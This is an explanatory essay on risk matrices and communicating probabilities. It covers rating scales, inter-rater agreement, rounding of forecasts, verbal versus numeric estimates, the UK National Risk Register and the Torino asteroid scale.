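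Steps like these are easy to misread. If the rows are labelled 1 to 5, cutting a risk from 5 to 4 looks the same as cutting it from 2 to 1, but the first change could lower the likelihood from 50% to 10% and the second from 0.5% to 0.1%. Experts make similar mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of ecologists in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when both scales were logarithmic.

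In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks. The average scores were 7.60 for the standard matrix, 7.20 for the square one, 7.75 for the one with growing cells and 7.21 for the text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small, so the standard matrix had no clear advantage over a paragraph when people considered one or two risks at a time.

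In the second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, the researchers changed the labels. Half of the participants saw steps labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step was five times the one before. They also varied the format and whether the explanation of the scale was in a separate key or built into the axes or text:

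| Format | Explanation | Score with labels 1 to 5 | Score with labels 1 to 625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix | Built in | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Matrix with growing cells | Separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Matrix with growing cells | Built in | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | Separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | Built in | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Overall, the new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39 out of 18, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations and by far the largest effect in either experiment. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could largely read off the new labels. But most of the effect remained when the researchers left those questions out.

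Labels up to 625 also helped readers of plain text. With a separate key, the text with these labels scored 10.91, higher than every matrix with labels from 1 to 5. People needed a number that showed the size of each step, and the grid mattered much less. But on a broader score that included simple questions about reading off a risk's position, both kinds of matrix beat the text, averaging about 14 out of 24 compared with 12.9.

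Even with the better labels, people got about four in ten of the comparison questions wrong. They also did slightly worse on the simplest questions, perhaps because the labels were unfamiliar, and 42% said they preferred the labels 1 to 5, while 35% preferred the new ones. The participants were members of the public, most of whom had never used a matrix. A safety engineer who uses one every week might gain less from new labels, or might need some practice first.

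The format of the probabilities can also matter. In the first experiment, the matrix showed one band as "1 in 500 to 1 in 100", a format that often leads people to misjudge which of two risks is larger. For the second experiment, Sutherland and colleagues changed this to "1 to 5 in 500", so that a larger number always meant a larger risk.

### Agreement and luck

Clear labels make sure that everyone reads a rating the same way, but people may still choose different ratings for the same case. Researchers test for this by giving several raters the same cases and comparing their answers. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which the raters agree, can be very misleading.

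Two recent reviews of medical records show that nearly identical percentages of agreement can differ in how far they exceed chance. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors agreed on whether a prisoner had suffered avoidable harm in 92.9% of 3,447 cases, which was barely better than chance. In *Incidence and Severity of Nurse‐Sensitive Adverse Events in Older Adults*, two reviewers agreed on 25 of 27 hospital records, or 92.6%, and their agreement was very good even after allowing for chance.

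The difference lies in how often the raters would have agreed by chance. Suppose two doctors each pick 4% of cases at random and report harm in those. They will both say "no harm" in about 92% of cases without having read a single record. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.12 in the prison review and 0.81 in the hospital review, which implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 92% in the prisons and 61% in the hospital. The prison doctors agreed with the research team on only 69% of another 335 cases, but kappa was higher, at 0.37, because less agreement was expected by chance in those cases.

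Assessors of rare catastrophes are in much the same position as the prison doctors. If they put almost every risk in the bottom row, they will agree almost all the time, whether or not they can recognise the one risk that belongs higher up. Kappa can reveal this problem, but when one answer is rare, a handful of disagreements is enough to lower it sharply.

### How often raters choose the same band

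In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020), 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals read nine descriptions of errors, such as an overdose or an operation on the wrong part of the body, and put each error into one of seven categories, from a near miss to an event that may have contributed to a death. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for whether the harm was temporary or permanent.

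Agreement depended on the case. For surgery at the wrong site, 71% of the nurses chose the highest category, and two nurses picked at random would have agreed 57% of the time. For a mislabelled specimen, 38% chose moderate harm, 23% chose severe harm and 36% chose the category for a possible death, so two nurses picked at random would have agreed a third of the time. Presumably, some nurses rated what had happened to the patient and others rated what such an error could lead to.

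American raters have done only somewhat better. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys of hospital quality and safety managers, who used successive versions of a harm scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Kappa was 0.51 for the earlier version and 0.47 for the later one. With either version, fewer than 60% of the managers agreed on a single score in three of the nine scenarios. Lee and colleagues cite another study, of nurses with up to five years' experience, in which kappa was 0.48.

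Researchers also use a verbal scale for kappa, and it has the same problems as other verbal scales. Values from 0.01 to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". The Korean figure for harm was 0.205 before rounding, which falls in the gap between slight and fair. The nurses' 0.48 counts as moderate, but AHRQ PSNet (2015), the agency's patient safety website, called their agreement relatively poor.

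Agreement can be higher between two researchers who work closely together. In *Getting the whole story*, which compares patients' complaints with staff reports, two people rated the harm in 101 of the patients' reports and reached a kappa of 0.63. They weighted kappa so that small disagreements counted less than large ones, and they left out reports with too little information about harm. Both choices would tend to raise the figure.

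All of these people rated only the severity of events that had already happened. An assessor using a risk matrix has to forecast the severity and also choose a likelihood. Suppose two assessors choose the same severity column and the same likelihood row 60% of the time each. If their disagreements about severity and likelihood are unrelated, they will choose the same cell only 36% of the time, although they may sometimes choose different cells of the same colour.

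In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo tested how consistently analysts rated risks with workplace safety matrices. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, to compare different analysts' ratings with one another and each analyst's ratings with their own later ones. In most cases, alpha was below 0.6 for both comparisons, for the risk level as well as for the ratings behind it. A factory's safety priorities could therefore depend on who carried out the assessment, or when. The analysts' disagreement with their own earlier ratings is especially worrying because it can't come from differences in training or definitions between analysts.

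### Training, wording and second opinions

Lee and colleagues blame a lack of education for the low agreement among the Korean nurses and call for training in how to assess harm. Their explanation is plausible, but their survey didn't test it. Nearly all of the nurses (98.6%) had already had some training in patient safety, though only 63% had covered the grades and criteria for reporting incidents. The researchers gave the nurses no instruction in the scale before the survey.

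A better test comes from *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, in which nine American physicians, nurses and pharmacists rated 400 cases with AHRQ's scale after a standard training session. Their kappa was 0.51, about the same as that of the managers in the earlier surveys. The comparison is rough because the cases were different and the clinicians' kappa assumed that raters choosing at random would use every category equally often, which can raise the result but not lower it. If training helped, the effect was too small to stand out.

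The evidence on experience is mixed. In the survey of the later AHRQ scale, kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.58 when the researchers counted only the more experienced managers. Among the nine trained clinicians, however, more experience didn't consistently bring more agreement, and Carvalho and Melo found that experience made no apparent difference to workplace assessments.

Rewriting the definitions may only shift the disagreement to other categories. Managers using AHRQ's earlier scale had trouble distinguishing injuries that needed only additional treatment from temporary harm. With the later scale, which had different categories, managers had trouble distinguishing moderate harm from mild or severe harm. The trained clinicians agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, which makes sense because anyone can check whether a patient died. Definitions based on facts, such as a night in hospital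 or a second operation, should therefore work better than adjectives. Likelihood bands can be defined this way only when there are records to count.

A more elaborate procedure doesn't necessarily help either. In a British experiment published in January 2025, 30 doctors, nurses and pharmacists rated 50 medication errors with a new tool based on a risk matrix. They estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was, rather than choosing one cell, and the tool combined their answers into a score from 0 to 10. The average scores clearly separated errors with different known outcomes, but an existing scale did this just as well, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated.

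What did make ratings more reliable was using more raters. With either tool in the British experiment, it took at least three judges to reach a reliability of 0.8, where 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between the errors. For the trained American clinicians, the projected reliability reached 0.85 with more than two raters. The reason is that some people are too strict on a given case and others too lenient, and these errors partly cancel out. If one rater has a reliability of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

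reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.6, the average of two raters' scores has a reliability of 0.75, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.82. Asking two colleagues to rate an important risk independently is therefore an easy way to improve reliability, and probably a better use of time than a lecture on the scale.

Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. If everyone in a company underestimates how often its valves stick, the average of three employees' estimates will still be too low. Averaging also fails when raters disagree about what to rate. If one nurse rates a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm and another as a possible death, the middle category is severe harm, which neither chose. The hospital needs a rule about whether to rate the actual outcome or the possible one.

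## Do numerical bands create false precision?

False precision means stating a judgment in finer detail than the knowledge behind it supports. The officer at the caravan park had river records to support a 9.6% chance of a flood over ten years. If an officer without records had written the same figure after a walk along the bank, it would have been falsely precise. We therefore can't identify false precision by counting decimal places.

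A band can also be falsely precise. If an assessor can't rule out a probability of either 0.3% or 30%, the 1% to 10% band is too narrow to express that uncertainty.

A band can also be so coarse that it discards what the assessor knows. If the first officer records only "1% to 10%", a reader who multiplies the band's middle value of about 3% by three deaths gets 0.09 expected deaths instead of 0.29. Wider bands reduce the risk of false precision but discard more knowledge, so the right width depends on how much assessors know, which researchers can measure when the outcomes of forecasts are known.

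### The case against numbers

In 2011, President Obama's advisers estimated the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates reportedly ranged from 35% to 95% (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Obama questioned whether such figures "disguised uncertainty as opposed to actually providing you with more useful information". The evidence was circumstantial, and nobody had a long record of similar cases from which to calculate a percentage.

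A president who hears "60%" may mistake a hunch for a figure from a tested model and send soldiers into danger because of it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) quotes Mark Lowenthal, who asks in a leading intelligence textbook how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". It also quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that some matters offer no scientific basis for calculating any probability. If that is right, the finer digits are noise. They may even make forecasts worse, because people tend to be overconfident and a coarse category can pull an extreme forecast back towards the middle.

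Verbal estimates can also hide disagreement, as the bin Laden case shows. The CIA first told Obama there was a "strong possibility" that bin Laden was at the Abbottabad compound. When Obama pressed for a more explicit estimate, the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. Morell explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraq's weapons were a reason to distrust circumstantial evidence. Obama could weigh that argument only because the numbers had revealed the disagreement.

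In 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. But they wrote that the invasion plan had "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the finer digits carry information by removing them from a large set of forecasts and checking whether accuracy fell. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In total, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams and gave some an hour of training. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters".

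The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the band it fell in. They used two bands to represent phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is probably true, and three to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried two sets of seven bands, one with equal widths and one with the unequal widths of the official American intelligence scale.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

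Suppose a forecaster gives 95% for each of 100 events. With three equal bands, the top band runs from 67% to 100%, so every 95% becomes 83.3%. The effect on the score depends on how many of the events happen:

| Events that happen | Score at 95% | Score at 83.3% | Effect of rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 0.0475 | 0.0611 | 29% worse |
| 80 of 100 | 0.1825 | 0.1611 | 12% better |

In general, if the forecast is p and the events happen with frequency q:

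average Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Rounding can't change the first term. It raises the second term if it moves the forecast away from the true frequency, and lowers it if it moves an overconfident forecast closer. The results of the rounding study could therefore have favoured coarse bands.

For most people, it didn't. The table shows how much worse the scores became on the average question, with the median question in brackets:

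| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Seven official bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
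| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The figure of 562% overstates the typical effect of rounding because it is an average of percentage changes, which a few questions can dominate. For example, if a superforecaster gives 99% to something that happens, the score is 0.0001, and rounding the forecast to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as much. The medians are a better guide, but even on the median question, two bands more than doubled the superforecasters' error.

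Using seven well-chosen bands reduced ordinary forecasters' accuracy by less than 1%. The losses became serious with two or three bands, and were largest for the most accurate forecasters. A stricter test looked for the smallest number of bands that caused no detectable loss of accuracy, which was about 11 for the average superforecaster. Training, teamwork and practice were associated with finer useful distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for overall accuracy.

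Near-certain forecasts were the exception. The researchers also used a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On this score, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of their band improved the median for all forecasters by 7.5% but worsened the superforecasters' median by 55%. Many people's extreme forecasts were therefore falsely precise, because rounding would have made them more accurate.

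The volunteers all gave percentages, and the researchers rounded them afterwards. People who have to answer in words from the start might judge differently, and only an experiment that randomly assigns people to answer in words or percentages can show whether they do.

### Do percentages make people overconfident?

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran such an experiment with national security officials at the US National War College, most of them military officers. The officials answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some gave percentages, while others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

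Officials who gave percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average than those who used words. Their estimates were also more certain, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used words. This extra certainty accounted for the whole gap in scores. Among the more accurate half of the officials, scores did not differ significantly between the two formats.

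The rounding study measured something different, so this result doesn't contradict it, though it seems to. To compare the formats fairly, the researchers converted every answer, including the percentages, to one of seven values before scoring it, so finer distinctions couldn't improve anyone's score. The experiment shows that some people give more extreme answers when they use percentages, which is a real drawback, but it can't show that the detail in a percentage is worthless. The size of the gap also depended on the number assigned to each phrase, and two other reasonable conversions reduced it to 6% and 8%.

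People are also overconfident when they express probabilities in words instead of numbers. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The average Brier score for the numerical answers was 0.280, which is worse than the 0.25 an official would have scored by answering 50% to everything.

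These were quick survey answers, and careful analysis may be better. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident if anything. Brief training also helped. Officials randomly chosen to spend about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). An organisation worried about false precision would probably gain more from giving its assessors feedback like this than from banning percentages.

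### What readers do with the numbers

Obama's worry was about the person who receives the estimate. In their other experiment, Friedman and colleagues gave 208 of the War College officials three fictional proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some officials read the probabilities as words and others as percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for taking the action and for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, the officials who saw percentages should have supported action more and waiting less.

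Support for acting was 0.10 points lower with percentages than with words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect was much clearer among 199 students on another advanced military course, who read only the hostage case. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public, percentages lowered support for the three proposals by an average of 0.45 points.

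The researchers left the reason open, but the hostage case suggests that numbers may make it easier to work out the overall chance of success. In words, it was "likely" that the hostages were in the compound and "very likely" that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were, which sounds promising. In numbers, the chances were 65% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages, whom the captors would almost certainly kill if the raid failed.

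Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. A commander may therefore hear "very likely" as encouragement. They also found that numbers don't always make a forecaster more credible. Among forecasters who had given a low probability, using numbers helped the credibility of those who turned out to be wrong but hurt the credibility of those who turned out to be right.

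The hostage experiment is good evidence against the idea that percentages make officials reckless, but both versions of the story included a warning that the estimates were subjective and that the analysts had incomplete information. A "65%" on a slide without that warning might have a different effect. More caution also isn't always better, since delaying a rescue can lead to deaths too.

### Bands are hard to calculate with

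People who use risk estimates often have to combine several of them. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, tested how well people do this in four experiments with 783 participants, some of them intelligence analysts. Each participant averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities, given either as exact numbers or as words. Those given exact numbers were more accurate and more consistent, partly because they were more likely to work out an answer in their heads instead of guessing. The advantage of numbers held for the analysts too.

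The fourth experiment also tested numerical ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80, which gave no computational advantage over words. The bands in a risk matrix are ranges of this kind, so the result is awkward for people who design them.

Ranges make probabilities harder to combine. Suppose an accident happens only if four safeguards fail in turn, and each has a 70% to 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying the lower ends gives 24%, the upper ends 41% and the middle values 32%. A reader has to do all three calculations or know which one to choose. A designer can help by printing a middle value beside each band.

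### A precise number and its resilience

A single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and readers can't reliably tell this from the width of a band. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) proposes that forecasters state their best estimate without rounding it, then separately state its resilience, meaning how much the estimate would be likely to change with further evidence or thought.

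Lewis compares a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a place someone has never heard of. They might answer 50% to both. More information will hardly change the first estimate, because coins are roughly fair, but a few seconds of searching online will move the second to nearly 0% or 100%.

For an estimate between these extremes, a forecaster might put the chance that the United Nations declares a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that five more hours of work would probably move it by about six percentage points. The forecaster can say how far the estimate may move but shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average. If research is equally likely to lead to 6% or 18%, the average is still 12%. If the forecaster expected the estimate to fall on average, it should already be lower.

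The resilience helps in deciding whether to do the five hours of work. If an aid agency would spend its money differently at 6% than at 18%, the research may be worth doing. If it has to decide today, it should use 12%.

One objection is that the last digit of most people's forecasts is worthless. In the rounding research, rounding ordinary forecasters' estimates to the nearest 10% did not detectably reduce their accuracy. Lewis replies that a loss can be real but too small to detect, and that even an unreliable distinction between 10% and 12% can be right on average. This reply is reasonable for well-calibrated forecasters but weaker for overconfident ones, whose extreme estimates improved with rounding.

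Rounding 12% down to 10% lowers every later product by a sixth. Another objection is that the gain from not rounding is still too small to matter, and that a decision which changes between 10% and 12% is too fragile to trust. Lewis argues that if a decision is this sensitive to a guess, that is a reason to improve the guess. If nobody can improve it in time, the unrounded figure is still slightly better on average.

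A harder problem is that, in ordinary conversation, "12%" suggests the speaker has done some calculation, while "about 10%" doesn't. Stating the resilience corrects this impression only if listeners hear it and pass it on, and someone briefing a minister may well keep the 12% and drop the rest. Forecasters can also be overconfident about resilience itself, but they can check this by recording how far they expect an estimate to move and comparing that with how far it does. Stating resilience also takes more words, and Lewis accepts that it would be absurd for someone making a quick trip into town.

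An assessor could use the same method in a risk matrix by writing "3%; a week of tests could move this to 1% or 8%" beside the cell. The note for another risk in the same row might be "3%; unlikely to move". The colour of the cell can't show that the first risk needs testing before anyone spends much money on it.

### Where this evidence stops

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and every question had to have an answer before the study ended. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within their data but had no forecasts that ran for many years.

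The evidence is even thinner for very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster puts it at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. By the formula above, this error adds only about 0.0001 to the average Brier score. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to such errors, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. The researchers therefore changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before calculating this score, which affected 19% of the forecasts.

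More questions of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Among 380 independent events, the chance that even one would occur is about 0.04% if each has a one-in-a-million chance, and about 0.4% if each has a one-in-100,000 chance. Either way, almost certainly none would occur, so we couldn't tell from the record which forecaster was right. Forecasters' success with percentages on questions about elections and missile tests is therefore no evidence that anyone can tell these two probabilities apart by judgment. The survey of NATO officials gives some reason to doubt it, since those who called a statement certainly true or certainly false were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

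## What happens when the event is catastrophic and very rare?

Very rare catastrophes fall in a matrix's highest severity band and lowest likelihood band, both of which are open-ended. In MIL-STD-882E, an accident that kills one mechanic therefore gets the same severity rating as a war that ends civilisation.

A designer can set an upper limit on the severity axis. About eight billion people are alive, so ten bands that each cover a factor of ten would run from one death to the death of everyone. The likelihood axis is harder to limit at the low end because repeatedly dividing a probability by ten never reaches zero, so the last row has to hold all rarer events however many rows the designer adds.

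Counting deaths may also be the wrong way to measure the most extreme events. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from living. A severity scale based on deaths puts both wars in the same band, so anyone who agrees with Parfit needs a separate category for extinction.

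### The UK National Risk Register

The British government has to rate possible catastrophes alongside floods and rail crashes. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Each gets a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood and another for impact, the Register's word for severity:

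| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The figures for deaths and costs come from the previous edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limits for a Moderate risk in the new edition.

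Each step up the likelihood scale makes an event roughly five times more likely. Each step up the impact scale represents about five times as many deaths but ten times the cost, so the financial loss equated with one death rises from about £1 million at a score of 1 to between £5 million and £10 million at a score of 4. Sutherland and colleagues, who found that readers struggled with the Register's steps, described the impact scale in an earlier edition as only ordinal. The 2025 edition describes it as logarithmic.

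The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, disruption to essential services and damage to the environment. In the 2025 edition, assessors scored each kind from 0 to 5 and combined the results. The 2026 guide says that the most severe consequences drive the score, which is safer because a low score for one kind of harm can't offset a high score for another.

The top impact band covers a much wider range than the others. The UK has about 69 million people, and if the fivefold steps continued above 1,000 deaths, seven more bands would be needed to include them all. The bottom likelihood band is similarly wide. Nine more fivefold steps below 0.2% would only reach a probability of about one in a billion.

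These open bands meet in the cell for catastrophic risks with a likelihood below 0.2%. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths belongs in this cell and amounts to 30,000 expected deaths. That is 50 times the 600 expected deaths from a 30% chance of 2,000 deaths, which belongs in the worst cell of the matrix. Colouring the first cell red wouldn't solve this, because it also holds risks with almost no expected loss.

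Differing assessment periods add a smaller distortion. The government rates accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts over two, because those threats change faster. It then plots both on one matrix. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3. At the same yearly rate, its chance over five years would be 9.7%, which scores 4.

The government also groups some sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. If one attack in a group scores 5 for impact and another scores 1, the average is 3, which stands for 41 to 200 deaths, but the two attacks would kill over 500 people on average.

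### The reasonable worst case

A pandemic could kill hundreds of people or millions, so assessors have to decide how severe a pandemic they are rating. The government tells them to describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, and for a pandemic, it is one in which up to half the population falls ill. The likelihood score is the chance of at least one event like the scenario, not of any flood or outbreak.

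The purpose, according to a method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), is to avoid comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. This is an advantage over letting each assessor choose how bad an event to imagine, as the officer at the caravan park did. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* stresses that the Register is a planning tool and doesn't predict events.

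A drawback of this method is that it deliberately leaves out the extremes. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million. The smaller disaster accounts for 1,000 expected deaths and the larger one for 10,000, so an assessor who discards the larger one as highly unlikely discards ten-elevenths of the expected deaths. That is acceptable when deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready, but it makes the Register a poor guide to how much a country should spend on preventing the larger disaster.

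Even the remaining scenarios are hard to place. The 2025 edition shows uncertainty with lines extending from each dot. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic for a widespread digital outage, one of the new risks in 2026. Those ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

Two parts of the government also seem to disagree about how likely a pandemic is. The Register gives the pandemic scenario a 5% to 25% chance over five years. The UK Health Security Agency uses a similar method and the same five-year period in its *Health Security Risk Assessment*. Le Net (2026), in *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, reports that the agency put the chance of a pandemic of influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%. The scenarios may differ in severity, which would explain the gap, but a reader can't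 tell from the two scores alone.

### What the pandemic exposed

In the Register, the government had rightly ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade before Covid-19. But it had planned for influenza, and projected that a new infectious disease of another kind might kill up to 100 people. By the time of a House of Lords (2023) debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK. On today's impact scale, 100 deaths score 3 and 211,000 score 5. That two-point gap implies about 25 times as many deaths, but the actual toll was more than 2,000 times the projected maximum.

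A House of Lords committee concluded in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government's method was biased against unlikely, high-impact events. The committee thought that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence, especially about which risks to prioritise. It also objected that the method missed risks that trigger one another, as when a power failure stops the water supply. Hilton had told the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the UK was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

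The Cabinet Office had already asked engineers in January 2021 to review the method. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* recommended basing decisions more on impact and preparedness and less on likelihood. It also recommended using several scenarios for each risk and timing reviews by how fast a risk changes instead of at fixed intervals.

Using several scenarios would have helped most with Covid-19, because the government's mistake was to picture the wrong disease. The advice about likelihood is sound for capabilities that serve many emergencies, such as spare hospital beds or a contact-tracing system. It works less well when a government must choose between a vaccine factory and a backup for satellite navigation, because the better choice depends partly on which disaster is more likely.

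The UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted the "spirit" of the peers' report. By then, the government had adopted many of the engineers' recommendations. It now reassesses individual risks when new evidence arrives and uses more varied scenarios. It also moved slow-moving risks, such as climate change and the effects of artificial intelligence, to a separate analysis because it judged that scoring probability and impact works less well for them. The UK government (2025) said in June that its reforms still had to go further.

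The criticism about linked risks has continued. *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report* (Raj, 2026) describes a November 2026 report in which another Lords committee said that existing plans were largely out of date and still treated emergencies one at a time. If a cyberattack, a blackout and a water shortage would probably happen together, plotting them as three separate dots on a matrix understates the danger.

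### The Torino scale

Asteroids are unusual because scientists can calculate both the probability and the severity of an impact. They use telescope observations to estimate the range of orbits an asteroid could be on, and the share of those orbits that hit the Earth gives the probability. The severity is the energy of the collision, which depends on the asteroid's mass and speed.

The planetary scientist Richard Binzel combined these two quantities in a scale from 0 to 10, which astronomers adopted at a meeting in Turin in 1999. Each level also has a colour:

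| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Almost no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage |
| 1 | Green | A routine discovery with no unusual danger |
| 2 to 4 | Yellow | Deserves astronomers' attention; 3 and 4 mean at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5 to 7 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global devastation |
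| 8 to 10 | Red | A certain collision, with local, regional or global effects |

The Torino scale for asteroid impacts is a risk matrix with numbered regions instead of square cells. Some borders between regions slope, so a larger asteroid reaches level 1 at a lower probability than a smaller one, and the borders follow expected loss more closely than a grid can. Astronomers also use the scale's wording to tell the public how worried to be. In 2005, they rewrote it to make clear that levels 2 to 4 call for more observations, not alarm.

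Even on the Torino Scale, the top band has no upper limit on severity. Level 10 covers any certain collision that could cause a global climatic catastrophe, so it includes both an asteroid that ruins harvests for several years and one that kills every human being.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated from its brightness that it was 40 to 90 metres across. The range was wide because a small, shiny asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. Volume grows with the cube of width, so the larger size implied about 11 times as much mass and energy as the smaller. At either size, it could have destroyed a city but not a continent.

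NASA's estimates of the impact probability then rose and fell within a month:

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Just over 1% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

The probability rose steadily, tripling in three weeks, and then halved in a day, but the level stayed at 3 throughout. The next day the level fell to 1. Someone following only the level would have seen no change until then. News reports mostly gave the percentage, and its rise looked ominous.

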